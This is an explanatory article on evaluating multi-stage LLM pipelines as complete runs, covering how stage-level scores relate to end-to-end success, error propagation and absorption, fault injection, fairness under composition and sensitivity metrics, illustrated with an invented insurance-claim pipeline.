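# Evaluating multi-stage LLM pipelines as whole executions

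## Pipelines, stages and runs

A multi-stage LLM pipeline is software that handles a request in several connected steps, at least two of which are calls to a large language model (LLM). The other steps are mostly ordinary code, such as a search through a document store or a check that a field is not empty. Each step is a *stage* with its own input and output, and one stage's output usually becomes part of the next stage's input. Evaluators can score the stages one at a time or score complete executions, from the request to the final result, and the two approaches can give quite different results for the same system.

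A single model call has one prompt and one response, so grading the response covers everything the user will see. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide, describes the basic form of pipeline, prompt chaining, in which each call processes the output of the previous one. A chain takes longer than a single call, but each call has an easier task, and the developer can add a programmatic check between steps to catch a request that has gone wrong.

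Matei Zaharia and colleagues named this family of designs "compound AI systems" in a 2024 post for Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) identifies that post as the term's first appearance. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original definition, a system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, and notes that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline".

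### Pipelines and agents

In a pipeline the developer decides beforehand which steps exist and how they connect, whereas in an agent the model chooses the next step. An agent might search, read the result, search again and then run some code, without the developer having specified that order. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) describes this as the difference between an explicit workflow and an implicit one that emerges while the system is running.

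Real systems can be both pipelines and agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose "agents" were in production or pilot use, and found that 16 of the 20 followed a workflow laid out in advance. One of these systems helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It always runs a coverage lookup, a review of medical necessity and a search for risks, but the model chooses what to do within each step. The system is therefore a pipeline in which each of the three steps is a small agent. Only one of the 20 teams let its system explore without constraints, and only in a sandbox. Pan and colleagues warn against reading such counts as fixed prevalence figures, since they found many participants through their own networks and finished collecting data in November 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

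A pipeline with a fixed design can also take different paths for different requests. Lee and colleagues describe the system as a graph. Stage *i* turns its input *X*ᵢ into an output *Y*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ; Θᵢ), where Θᵢ stands for the stage's settings, including its prompt. Each possible connection from stage *i* to stage *j* has a switch, *c*ᵢⱼ(τ), with the value 1 or 0, where τ is the request plus whatever the earlier stages have returned. Because the switches depend on τ, a missing document can send one request through extra stages while another goes straight through the same graph.

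Most of what holds for evaluating pipelines also holds for agents, because an agent's execution is a series of steps with inputs and outputs too. The main practical difference is that an evaluator can compare the second stage across a thousand pipeline executions, but a thousand agent executions may have no second stage in common.

### One claim, four stages

Insurers already handle some claims this way. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims over food that spoils during a power cut. It has seven components, which Allianz calls agents. A planner starts the process, a security component oversees it, and others check the coverage, the weather and signs of fraud, and work out the amount. The last one writes a summary for a human, who decides on the payment. Allianz says a claim reaches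 that human review less than five minutes after filing. Its later article, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, says claims under 500 Australian dollars take less than one day to process overall, down from about seven. The first article doesn't report how often the seven components arrive at the right recommendation.

A simpler, invented pipeline is enough to show how one would find out. It has four stages:

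1. Extract the facts from the documents that the policyholder sent.
2. Retrieve the policy wording that applies.
3. Decide whether the insurer pays, and how much.
4. Write the letter.

The first, third and fourth stages are model calls, and the second is a search.

Suppose a washing machine hose bursts on 3 March 2026 and ruins a kitchen floor. The policyholder sends in a claim form and a repair invoice for €1,800. When the policy renewed on 1 January 2026, the excess (the part of each loss that the policyholder pays) fell from €500 to €200. The correct payment is therefore €1,800 − €200 = €1,600.

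A *run* is one complete execution of the pipeline on one input, in this case the claim. It includes any retries and any effects on the outside world, such as a payment order. Its *trace* is the record of what each stage received, returned and did, in order.

| Stage | Received | Returned | Also in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the facts | Claim form, invoice | Burst hose, 3 March 2026, €1,800 | Model version, settings, length of input and output |
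| Retrieve the policy | Policy number, date and cause of loss | 2026 wording, water-damage clause, excess €200 | Search query, version of the document index |
| Decide | The facts and the clause | Covered, pay €1,600 | Model version, settings, length of input and output |
| Write the letter | The decision and the clause | A complete letter, at the second attempt | First draft without the amount, failed check, one retry, letter sent, payment order for €1,600 |

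Software engineers kept traces long before language models existed. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, builds a trace from "spans", each representing one unit of work. Its extension for language models, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, is still in development. It has fields for the model that the developer requested and the model that answered, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), the amount of text in and out, and the type of any error. The messages that a model received and its standing instructions are "opt-in" fields. A team that leaves them switched off will know which model made the decision about the kitchen floor, but may be unable to check which policy wording that model received.

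The last row of the table also includes information that the letter alone could not show. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide, calls a run a "trial" and separates the record of a trial from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but what matters is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The claims pipeline could fail in the same way, by sending a letter that promises €1,600 without anyone receiving an order to pay it.

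### Stage scores and run scores

A *stage score* is a judgement of one stage's output by itself. An evaluator would compare the extracted facts with the documents, and check whether the retrieval stage returned the wording that governs the claim. The decision should follow from the facts and the clause that the decision stage received, and the letter should be clear, complete and faithful to the decision.

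A *run score* is a judgement of the whole run, based on its final result, its trace or both. Runs can be scored in many ways, but pass or fail is enough for now. A run passes if the policyholder gets the right amount and a correct explanation. The run in the table passes, and its four stages also pass if the evaluator scores the letter after the retry.

Now suppose the search returns the 2025 wording. The two versions have water damage on the same page and differ only in the excess. The decision stage receives an excess of €500, subtracts it correctly and arrives at €1,300. The letter is courteous and well organised, quotes the clause accurately and explains the sum. An evaluator who saw only the letter and the decision behind it would find no fault. The run still fails, because the policyholder is paid €300 too little, even though three of the four stages handled their input correctly.

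The insurer might not hear about it either. Pan and colleagues studied an insurance-approval system whose team learns of mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients.

Retrieving the wrong policy text is a known difficulty in this kind of work. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) deals with finding the passage that settles whether a health insurance plan covers a given medical procedure. According to the paper, that passage may differ from the one closest in topic, and may be a short paragraph under another heading or in a rider to the policy. The paper's retrieval model was therefore trained on experts' selections of only the deciding passages from 172 plan documents, instead of on similarity of meaning. The kitchen-floor claim depends on finding the right year rather than the right passage,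 but a search based on similarity can get either one wrong.

A third run goes wrong at the start and ends well. The extraction stage misreads the handwriting on the form and records the date of the loss as 8 March instead of 3 March. By any reasonable standard that is a bad extraction, and the stage score should show it. But both dates fall in the same policy year, so the search returns the 2026 wording, the decision is €1,600, and the letter, which has no need to mention the date, is correct. The run passes. (A slip of the same size around New Year could have brought up the old wording and cost the policyholder €300.)

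Some claims systems have a stage meant partly to resolve such conflicts. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for actuaries, who estimate what claims will cost an insurer. Its first stage extracts facts from each document separately. The second combines the facts for each claim, gives more weight to recent documents and to certain document types, and resolves any contradictions. A later invoice with the right repair cost can therefore override an early estimate with the wrong one, but the same weighting could also let a misreading of the invoice override a correct estimate.

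### The pipeline as the deployment unit

A *deployment unit* is whatever an organisation puts into service, approves, changes or withdraws as one thing. For the claims system, that is the whole pipeline in a fixed configuration. The policyholder gets a letter and a payment, and cannot accept the extraction while declining the retrieval. A manager deciding whether the system may write to customers must also judge the pipeline as a whole. Stage scores can help the manager understand the system, but the manager does not decide separately whether to put the letter-writing stage into service.

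Evaluating a pipeline in a fixed configuration matters as much as evaluating it whole. Gravara and colleagues define a system configuration as an assignment of a model to every role in the workflow and a value to every parameter, and point out that changing any element can shift accuracy, speed and cost. The claims pipeline's configuration would include the prompts, the model used for each call, the retriever and its index, the checks between stages and the retry rule.

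The effects can be large even when the model stays the same. In *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent improved pipelines by first rewriting their prompts and then, where that seemed insufficient, changing their structure. One pipeline used two searches and four calls to GPT-4.1-mini to answer questions that require facts from several articles. With new prompts alone, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 37% to 73%. Another used GPT-5.4-mini to check factual claims against Wikipedia, and its score rose from 26 to 80 after the agent added more rounds of searching. The original prompts were minimal and the agent was trying to raise the scores, so an everyday edit will usually have a much smaller effect. Still, the model's name alone would not distinguish the original version of either pipeline from the improved one.

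The best value for one setting can also depend on another. Gravara and colleagues built a question-answering pipeline that retrieves *k* passages and then routes each question to either a small local model or a larger commercial one. The router chooses the local model only if its confidence that the question is easy meets a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, most questions went to the commercial model and accuracy was best with 5 passages. At 0.3, the commercial model received only the hardest questions and accuracy was best with 15. A team that tuned its retriever at the higher threshold and later lowered the threshold to save money would therefore end up with a badly tuned retriever. This was one research prototype tested on one set of questions, so the numbers will not carry over to other pipelines, but the same kind of dependence could plausibly occur in them.

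Replacing a model with a better one also creates a new configuration. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had fitted their prompts and tests so closely to one model that a newer model could break the workflow, and at least one team kept old models running alongside new ones. The provider can also change the model. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the requested and responding models because their names can differ. For example, a particular dated version might answer a request for "gpt-4". If the provider moves the general name to a new version, the insurer's configuration changes even if the insurer does nothing.

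Calling the changed pipeline a different system means that the old run scores describe the old configuration, whether its behaviour has changed a little or a lot. Even a seemingly minor change, such as turning off retries, can matter. In the first run, the letter-writing stage left out the amount, a check caught the omission, and a second attempt fixed it. If retries are turned off and the first draft goes out, the policyholder receives a letter that does not mention how much the insurer will pay, even though every prompt and model is the same as before.

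It is less clear how to treat changes to the documents. An insurer adds new policy wordings all the time. Strictly speaking, each addition to the index makes a new system, but evaluating it from scratch every week would be impractical. One workable compromise is to record the index version in every trace, as in the table above, and repeat the tests when a change is big enough to matter, such as the yearly renewal that put two almost identical wordings in the index.

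## Why stage scores do not determine the result of a run

Suppose the insurer keeps the configuration of its claims pipeline fixed, scores each of the four stages on 1,000 claims, and finds that each is right on 95% of them. The manager who must approve the system wants to know how many policyholders will get the right payment and a correct letter. The four scores don't determine that number, partly because of simple arithmetic and partly because a stage may behave differently inside the pipeline than it did in its test.

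### The chance that every stage is right

A *fault* is a stage output that differs from what the stage should have produced for its input. In the underpaid claim, the search output was a fault but the decision output was not, because the decision stage correctly handled the wrong excess it received.

The chance that a run contains no fault at all is

P(no fault) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that the first stage is right, p₂ is the chance that the second is right if the first was, and so on, with each chance measured only over runs with no earlier fault. This formula always holds. An ordinary stage score, however, is an average over all runs, including those that had already gone wrong. The two figures agree if faults are independent, meaning that a fault in one stage doesn't change the chance of a fault in another. The chance that all four stages are right is then 0.95⁴, or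 about 81%.

Without independence, the most one can do is count. In 1,000 runs each stage commits 50 faults, which makes 200 faults in total. If every fault falls in a different run, they spoil 200 runs and leave 800 clean, or 80%. If all four stages fail on the same 50 claims, 950 runs are clean, or 95%. The share can't be any higher, because each stage spoils 50 runs by itself. For stage scores s₁ to sₙ, the general rule is

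1 − [(1 − s₁) + … + (1 − sₙ)] ≤ P(no fault) ≤ the lowest of the scores

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative.

The 81% figure, which assumes independence, is near the bottom of the 80% to 95% range. Many real pipelines probably do better, because some inputs are hard for every stage and so faults cluster in the same runs. For example, if one claim in ten is messy, with bad scans and contradictory documents, and each stage is right on 68% of the messy claims and 98% of the others, every stage still scores 95% overall. Even if faults are independent within each group, the share of clean runs is 0.1 × 0.68⁴ + 0.9 × 0.98⁴, or about 85%. The runs that get through the early stages without a fault are mostly the easy ones, so p₂ is nearly 96% and p₄ is nearly 97%.

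### From faultless stages to a right result

The policyholder cares about the payment and the letter, and a clean run is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting those right. The chance of a right result is

P(success) = P(no fault) × a + P(some fault) × b

where *a* is the chance that a run without faults ends well, and *b* is the chance that a run with at least one fault ends well anyway. The second number measures *absorption*, which happens when later stages neutralise a fault. The pipeline absorbed the misread date of the loss, but the wrong excess went through to the final result, which is called *propagation*.

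With 81% of runs clean, *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.4, the success rate is 0.81 × 0.97 + 0.19 × 0.4, or about 86%, which is higher than the share of clean runs. With the same four stage scores, the success rate would be 79% if *b* were zero and 96% if *b* were 0.9. The 96% is higher than any single stage's score.

An evaluator can estimate *b* by comparing traces with final results, or by deliberately corrupting a stage's output and seeing how the run ends (fault injection). *b* is an average over very different faults. A slightly wrong date rarely matters, while a wrong excess changes almost every payment calculated from it. So *b* can change when the mix of claims changes, even if the pipeline stays the same.

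The formula also helps to test a popular argument against long pipelines, which is that errors must compound exponentially. At 95% per stage, ten stages would succeed 60% of the time and twenty stages 36%. This is correct if each stage has the same chance of a fault whatever happened before, if every fault is fatal, and if clean runs always succeed. But suppose that each stage spoils 5% of the runs that were fine so far and puts right 20% of the runs that had gone wrong. The share of runs in good order after *n* stages is then

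xₙ = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75ⁿ

which is 86% after four stages and 81% after ten, and never falls below 80%. With a repair rate of zero, the same calculation gives the exponential decline again. The 20% is an assumption, and some pipelines will have nothing like it, because a stage that receives only a wrong number usually has no means of noticing. Errors can therefore compound exponentially, but they don't have to. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, had already observed in systems from before the era of large language models that errors may spread, grow or disappear on their way through the components.

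### Inputs that a stage never met in its test

Evaluators often test a stage on curated inputs, since the right answer is much easier to write down for a clean input than for a garbled one. For the decision stage, they might prepare a hundred sets of correct facts, each paired with the correct clause. If these sets resemble what the earlier stages return when they work properly, the score is a good estimate of p₃.

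But it provides no information about *b*. One decision stage might refer a claim to a human when the dates of the policy and the loss don't match, while another might calculate a payment anyway. Both could get the same score on curated inputs, and the insurer would discover the difference only after the search returned a policy from the wrong year.

Curated inputs can also hide failures that affect some people more than others. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give the example of face identification, which only works on a face that another system has already detected. If the test images include only detected faces, the test will miss every detection failure. Suppose identification is 95% accurate on detected faces in two groups, but the detector finds 98% of the faces in one group and 80% in the other. The identification test would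 show no difference between the groups, but in actual use the system would identify about 93% of the people in the first group and 76% in the second.

According to Barocas and colleagues, evaluating the whole system makes it easier to find disparities that will harm people once it is in use, while evaluating the components makes it easier to find the causes.

### Stages that do not fit together

A run can also fail without a fault in any stage, which is why *a* may be below 1. Suppose the task is to solve the problem "Ana is four years older than Ben, and their ages add up to 30. How old is Ben?" If one stage is instructed to list the numbers and the question, then "4, 30, find Ben's age" is a correct output. But a later stage that receives only this list lacks the information that 4 is the difference between the ages and 30 is their sum.

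In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured what pipelines lose at such handovers. They tested 21 models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems. In one version of each pipeline, every stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. In the other, these stages also saw the original problem, while the model and the stages' instructions stayed the same. The biggest difference came from a four-stage pipeline using gemma-3-12B on the MATH-500 problem set. It solved 15.0% of the problems when the later stages saw only the previous output and 55.5% when they also saw the original problem. A single call to the same model solved 79.5%, so it was a better choice than the pipeline for these problems.

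The longer input doesn't seem to explain the gain. On the other problem set, Bu and colleagues gave the later stages a text that kept the original problem's layout but replaced nearly all the words with blanks, and this recovered none of the loss. The wording of a single instruction had a large effect. In a three-stage pipeline with gemma-3-12B, the instruction for one stage asked it to list the quantities and the question, and hiding the problem from the later stages lowered the score by 36.5 percentage points. When the instruction also asked for "every relationship stated between them", the drop was only 7.0 points. The same addition reduced the drop for all nine models they tested this way on MATH-500.

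These were fairly small models, and in maths one missing relationship can ruin the answer. But a better model doesn't necessarily prevent such losses. The newer gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in one call and still lost 37 points when its later stages couldn't see the original problem. Some of these losses may belong to *b* rather than *a*, because a stage that sees the original problem can also correct an earlier mistake.

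The claims pipeline could easily have the same weakness. An extraction stage that returns the date, cause and amount of the loss may follow its instruction exactly and still drop a remark that the hose had been dripping for months, which would decide the claim if the policy excludes gradual damage.

### Improvements that make the whole worse

Giving missing information to an early stage can make the final answer worse, even though it might be expected to help every later stage. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline that lost information between its second and third stages. On MATH-500, showing the original problem only to the second stage lowered final scores for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7 points. Showing it only to the third stage, after the loss, worked better for all seven. On the other problem set, the early repair hurt only three of the seven models.

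In a system that captioned photographs, Nushi and colleagues found that correcting one component's mistake could make the final caption worse. The first component listed the objects in the picture, the second wrote possible captions using only that list, and the third chose the best caption. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the list wrongly included a computer. Removing the computer made the caption worse, because the second component gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and wrote about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues also point out that developers may tune later components to suppress the mistakes of earlier ones, and that correcting those mistakes can then cause new failures.

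This could happen to the insurer through an ordinary prompt edit. Suppose the extraction stage always includes a €50 call-out fee in the repair cost, although the policy doesn't cover it. A developer notices and tells the decision stage to deduct €50. For a €900 invoice with a €200 excess, the pipeline now correctly pays €650. Months later, a new extraction model correctly leaves out the fee. The extraction score goes up, but the decision stage still deducts €50, so the policyholder gets €600 instead of €650.

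In that example, a second prompt edit would solve the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied a more stubborn version, which they call a self-defeating improvement. A new version of one model does better at its own task, yet a later model that uses its output does worse, even after the developers retrain the later model on the new output. They trace this to three parts of the later model's error:

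- The new output may be less useful for the later task, whatever model uses it, because the earlier model's score rewards the wrong things.
- The output may be more useful in principle, but the later model is too simple to take advantage of it.
- The later model could take advantage of it, but has too few training examples to learn how.

Wu and colleagues studied a system that detects cars and pedestrians from the images of two cameras. A model first estimates how far each point shifts between the two images, which indicates its distance. Training this model with a different objective reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but after retraining, the car detector's average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100. The new estimates were better for nearby objects and worse for distant ones, and most of the cars were relatively far away. One pedestrian detector's score fell further,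 from 34.42 to 27.64, although the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. When Wu and colleagues trained that detector on nearby pedestrians alone, the new estimates improved its results, because noise in the distant examples no longer interfered with its training.

The evidence from language-model pipelines is newer and harder to interpret. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, used a retail customer service pipeline that rewrites the request, makes a plan, chooses a tool and writes a reply. They replaced each stage's output with that of a stronger model and found that the tool-choosing stage, or router, contributed most to failures. They then added five examples of corrected mistakes to the router's prompt. On 111 test tasks, their measure of failure got worse for two of the three models they tried and barely changed for the third. Adding such examples to the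 rewriting stage instead gave better results with all three models. However, the improvement over the original pipeline was not statistically significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests.

Yoon and Kim suggest that the later stages had adapted to the router's usual errors. Signs of this adaptation were strong in the two models that got worse and absent in the third, but that is a correlation across only three models. If the later stages depended on the router's errors, correct choices should have caused problems too, yet when they replaced the router's choice with the correct one, failures fell sharply in both models they tested. The added examples may instead have led the router to choose worse tools. Yoon and Kim also measured failure by combining a language model's scores for the separate stages, and covered only the first action in each task, so the study doesn't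 show how many customers would have got what they asked for.

Changes that are safe individually can also do damage together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects fake medical images and revises itself in rounds. In one configuration, it accepted seven such changes at once. The balance between its two kinds of error then reversed. It recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds didn't restore the earlier balance.

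### When better stages make a better whole

The result of a run can change even if the quality of each model call stays the same. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 the same multiple-choice questions many times and took the majority answer. On several sets of questions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased.

Their explanation is that voting helps with easy questions and hurts with hard ones. More votes make the model's most likely answer more certain to win. A question is easy if that answer is right and hard if it is wrong. For one fact-checking question, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so enough votes would almost guarantee the wrong one.

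The table shows this calculation for questions with two possible answers. Each call is right 85% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, values that Chen and colleagues also used in a simulation. In the table, 60% of the questions are easy.

| Number of calls | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
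| 11 | over 99% | 25% | 70% |
| Very many | almost 100% | almost 0% | about 60% |

A single call is right 67% of the time in every row, but the system's accuracy ranges from 71% down to 60%. The calls in this experiment ran in parallel instead of in a chain, and newer models would answer many of the questions easily. The arithmetic still applies wherever a model's most likely answer is wrong.

Much of the work on improving pipelines nevertheless assumes that better stages make a better pipeline. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions for this. Its method, LLMSelector, goes through the stages and assigns each one the model that does best there. The analysis assumes that the final result never gets worse when the stages' results improve. It also assumes that the best model for a stage remains the best whatever models the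 other stages use, and that a better model in one stage never harms the work of another. Under these assumptions, choosing the best model for each stage also gives the best pipeline. The paper acknowledges that the assumptions about individual stages don't always hold. The call-out fee example violates the third assumption, since better extraction led to a worse decision.

These conditions apply to each task separately, so average scores can obscure whether they hold. A new extraction model might read 96% of dates correctly instead of 90%, but start to confuse December with January. Its average score would improve, but results would get worse on claims where the date decides the policy year. A higher stage score is therefore a good reason to expect better runs only if the stage still gets the cases that matter right and later stages can use a correct output at least as well as a faulty one.

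For some tasks, stage scores do predict the result of a run. In one of LLMSelector's tests, a pipeline first had to find an entry in a table and then solve the small sum in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found every entry but got the sums wrong, because it treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the sums but often picked the wrong entry. Claude scored 0% when used for both stages, and Gemini scored 30%. Using Claude for the first stage and Gemini for the second scored 100%. The models are old and the task is artificial, but each stage had a clear right answer and the handover between them was simple.

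Improving one stage may not improve the final result until another stage improves too. In a pipeline that used GPT-4o mini for both stages, switching only the first stage to Claude made the search for the entry more accurate but didn't change the final accuracy, because the second stage still couldn't do the sum. A team that kept only changes that improved the final score would have rejected this one, even though it was necessary.

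The size of an improvement can also depend on the other stages. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three retrieval methods and three models on 50 questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles. On a scale from 0 to 2, going from no retrieval to the best method raised the smallest model's score by 1.23 points and the largest model's by 0.65. The largest model already knew more of the answers. Better retrieval improved the results with both models, but a team that measured the gain with the small model would have expected almost twice the gain that the large one showed. Accordingly, Lee and colleagues' survey of methods for improving such systems defines the goal as the average score of the final output, with no separate term for the stages.

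### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Properties other than accuracy may also fail to carry over from the stages to the pipeline. Harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that a system can be unfair even if every part is perfectly fair by itself. They mainly use individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar with respect to a task have similar chances of a good outcome. If *D* measures how different two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances may differ by at most *D*.

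One of their examples is a web page with room for a single advertisement. An employer and a seller of household goods compete for it, and the seller wins whenever both bid. Take two people who are equally qualified for the job, so that *D* is 0 for the employer, who bids for each of them 80% of the time. The seller bids for one of them 60% of the time and for the other 10%, which is fair if their interest in household goods differs by at least that much. The chances of seeing the job advertisement are then

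(1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 32% and (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 72%

Both advertisers behave fairly, but two equally qualified people have very different chances of hearing about the job. Giving the employer priority wouldn't solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento show that for any two tasks on which people differ, and any rule for settling ties, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce an unfair result.

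As a remedy, they also suggest choosing the advertiser at random before anyone bids. With a coin toss, each of the two people would see the job advertisement 40% of the time. However, the space would stay empty more often. For the person less interested in household goods, it would be empty 55% of the time instead of 18%.

Combining fair decisions of the same kind can also produce an unfair result. Suppose two students differ by 0.1 in their qualifications, and two colleges each give the first student a 30% chance of admission and the second a 20% chance. Each college is fair because the 10-point gap in chances is no larger than the difference in qualifications. But if both students apply to both colleges, and the colleges decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are 51% and 36%, a 15-point gap that is larger than the difference in their qualifications allows.

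Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the components can't establish that a system is fair. It can't establish that the system is unfair either, because a careful design can combine seemingly unfair parts into a fair system. A test of the whole system can also miss the problem if it compares only broad groups. In one of their examples, a seller of household goods bids heavily to show ads to new mothers, and an employer notices that too few women see its job ad. The employer raises its bids for women in general until men and women see the ad equally often, but the extra views go to women without small children, and new mothers still rarely see it. The employer might not notice, because the law may forbid it to collect data on who is a parent.

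## How errors pass from one stage to the next

Stage scores don't measure *b*, the chance that a run with a fault still ends well. To estimate it, an evaluator has to follow a changed output through the pipeline. One method is to run the pipeline several times on the same input and compare the runs, since a language model often returns different outputs for identical prompts. The other is fault injection.

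### Comparing runs and injecting faults

Suppose the insurer runs the kitchen-floor claim twice. The extraction stage describes the cause as a burst hose in one run and as a leak in the other. The decision stage then pays €1,600 in the first run and refers the claim to a human in the second. The different description may have caused the different decision, but the decision model might also have changed its answer on identical input. If both stages read the same bad scan, it could also have made each stage's output vary independently.

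Comparing many pairs of runs helps to separate these explanations. If the decision varies as often when the extracted facts are identical as when they differ, the facts are probably not the reason. The evaluator can also use a regression to control for a stage's other inputs, but only if the traces include them.

Injection gives stronger evidence of cause, because the evaluator chooses which output to change and keeps everything else the same. It also covers faults that are too rare to turn up in a few thousand ordinary runs. But the result applies only to the injected fault. A decision stage may reject an excess of €50,000 and accept one of €500, so a test with only the €50,000 figure would make the pipeline look much safer than it is. Injection also doesn't measure how often each kind of fault occurs, which an evaluator needs in order to estimate *b* for real use.

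The choice of outcome also matters. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In chains, the share rose in steps as the error reached one agent after another. This share measures how far an error spreads, but an error can spread without doing harm, as when the misread date of the loss reached the search but did not affect the payment.

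### Measuring sensitivity in working pipelines

Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, use both methods. They treat a pipeline as a graph and call each connection from one stage to another an edge. To compare two runs, they calculate a distance between the outputs of each stage, and the calculation depends on the type of output:

- For a category, such as "covered" or "not covered", the distance is 0 if the two outputs match and 1 if they don't.
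- For a set, it is the share of elements that the two sets don't have in common. Two sets of 20 passages that share 15 contain 25 different passages, so the distance is 1 − 15/25 = 0.4.
- For an ordered list, it is the number of edits that would turn one list into the other, scaled by length.
- For a number, it is the difference divided by the larger of the two.
- For text, it is based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

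If an output has several fields, the overall distance is a weighted average. In the experiments, all fields had equal weight.

The *sensitivity* of the edge from stage *i* to stage *j* is then

σᵢⱼ = average of dⱼ / dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distance between the two runs' outputs at the earlier stage and dⱼ the distance at the later one. The average leaves out pairs with a dᵢ of 0.01 or less, because dividing by almost nothing gives a meaningless ratio. Nilayam and Nayak call an edge an amplifier if σ is above 1 and an absorber if it is below 1.

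These names describe only the size of a change. When the search returned the 2025 wording, the excess rose from €200 to €500, a distance of 0.6, and the payment fell from €1,600 to €1,300, a distance of about 0.19. The ratio is 0.31, so this edge would count as an absorber even though the policyholder lost €300. A changed output also isn't always worse. The distance increases when a letter explains the same payment in different words, or when one run avoids a mistake made in the other.

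A second measure, *occurrence-lift*, is about how often changes pass on:

λᵢⱼ = P(dⱼ > 0 given dᵢ > 0) − P(dⱼ > 0 given dᵢ = 0)

It is close to 1 if the later output nearly always changes when the earlier one does, and hardly ever changes otherwise.

Nilayam and Nayak collected over 8,200 traces from three pipelines. Two, called System P and System Q, are business chat assistants in production. The third is a public question-answering pipeline that writes a search query, retrieves passages, writes a second query, retrieves again and answers. The researchers set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, which should minimize variation, but 92% of System P's pairs of runs on the same request still differed somewhere in their outputs.

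In System P, a rewriter rephrases the request, a discovery stage retrieves documents, a planner chooses the next action and a composer writes the reply. Another stage classifies the request. The table gives results from 1,500 ordinary runs, three for each of 500 requests.

| Edge | Average ratio (σ) | Median ratio | Occurrence-lift (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter → discovery | 1.13 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
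| Planner → composer | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Classifier → planner | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Discovery → composer | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Rewriter → planner | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Discovery → planner | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Two edges amplified changes and four absorbed them. Both amplifying edges had an average ratio close to 1, but changes didn't typically pass through them at about their original size. The change shrank in 52% to 65% of pairs and grew by more than half in 12% to 23%, in extreme cases about sevenfold. Some of the large ratios came from the search, where changing one word in the query could bring up different documents.

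The classifier's results show why the two measures should be read together. Its lift is only 0.04, so the planner was almost as likely to change when the classification stayed the same as when it changed. Much of the classifier's σ of 0.86 may therefore come from the planner's own variation, although σ alone would suggest a fairly strong influence on the planner.

The same problem affects the public pipeline. Changes in its first query seemed to more than triple by the second query, with a σ of 3.2. But even when the first queries were nearly identical, the second queries differed by 0.28 on average. If two first queries are 0.05 apart, this background variation alone would produce a ratio of 5.6.

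System Q has the largest ratio, 9.0, between one of its two planners and the reranker, which reorders the search results. The ratio is this large partly because it is an average of the ratios for each pair, which gives much more weight to pairs in which the planner hardly changed. Over all pairs, the average distance was 0.18 for the planner and 0.54 for the reranker, a factor of three.

### Multiplying along a path

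Nilayam and Nayak predict a path's overall effect by multiplying the sensitivities along it, so a change that doubles at one edge and halves at the next should arrive at its original size. They tested this on two pairs of stages in System P. From the classifier to the composer, the product was 0.916 and the direct measurement was 0.879. From the rewriter to the composer, the product was 0.356 and the direct measurement was 0.366. They conclude that the approximation holds to within about 4%.

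Two matches in one pipeline are thin support, and averages of ratios don't multiply in general. For a single pair of runs, the overall ratio is exactly the product of the ratios along the path. For averages over many pairs, with *X* and *Y* as the ratios at two successive edges,

average(X × Y) = average(X) × average(Y) + covariance(X, Y)

Suppose half of the requests have a ratio of 0.2 at the first edge and 1.8 at the second, and the other half have 1.8 and then 0.2. Both edges average 1, so the product of the averages implies that changes keep their size, but every change shrinks to 0.36 of its original size. If instead half of the requests have 1.8 at both edges and the rest have 0.2 at both, the average overall ratio is 1.64.

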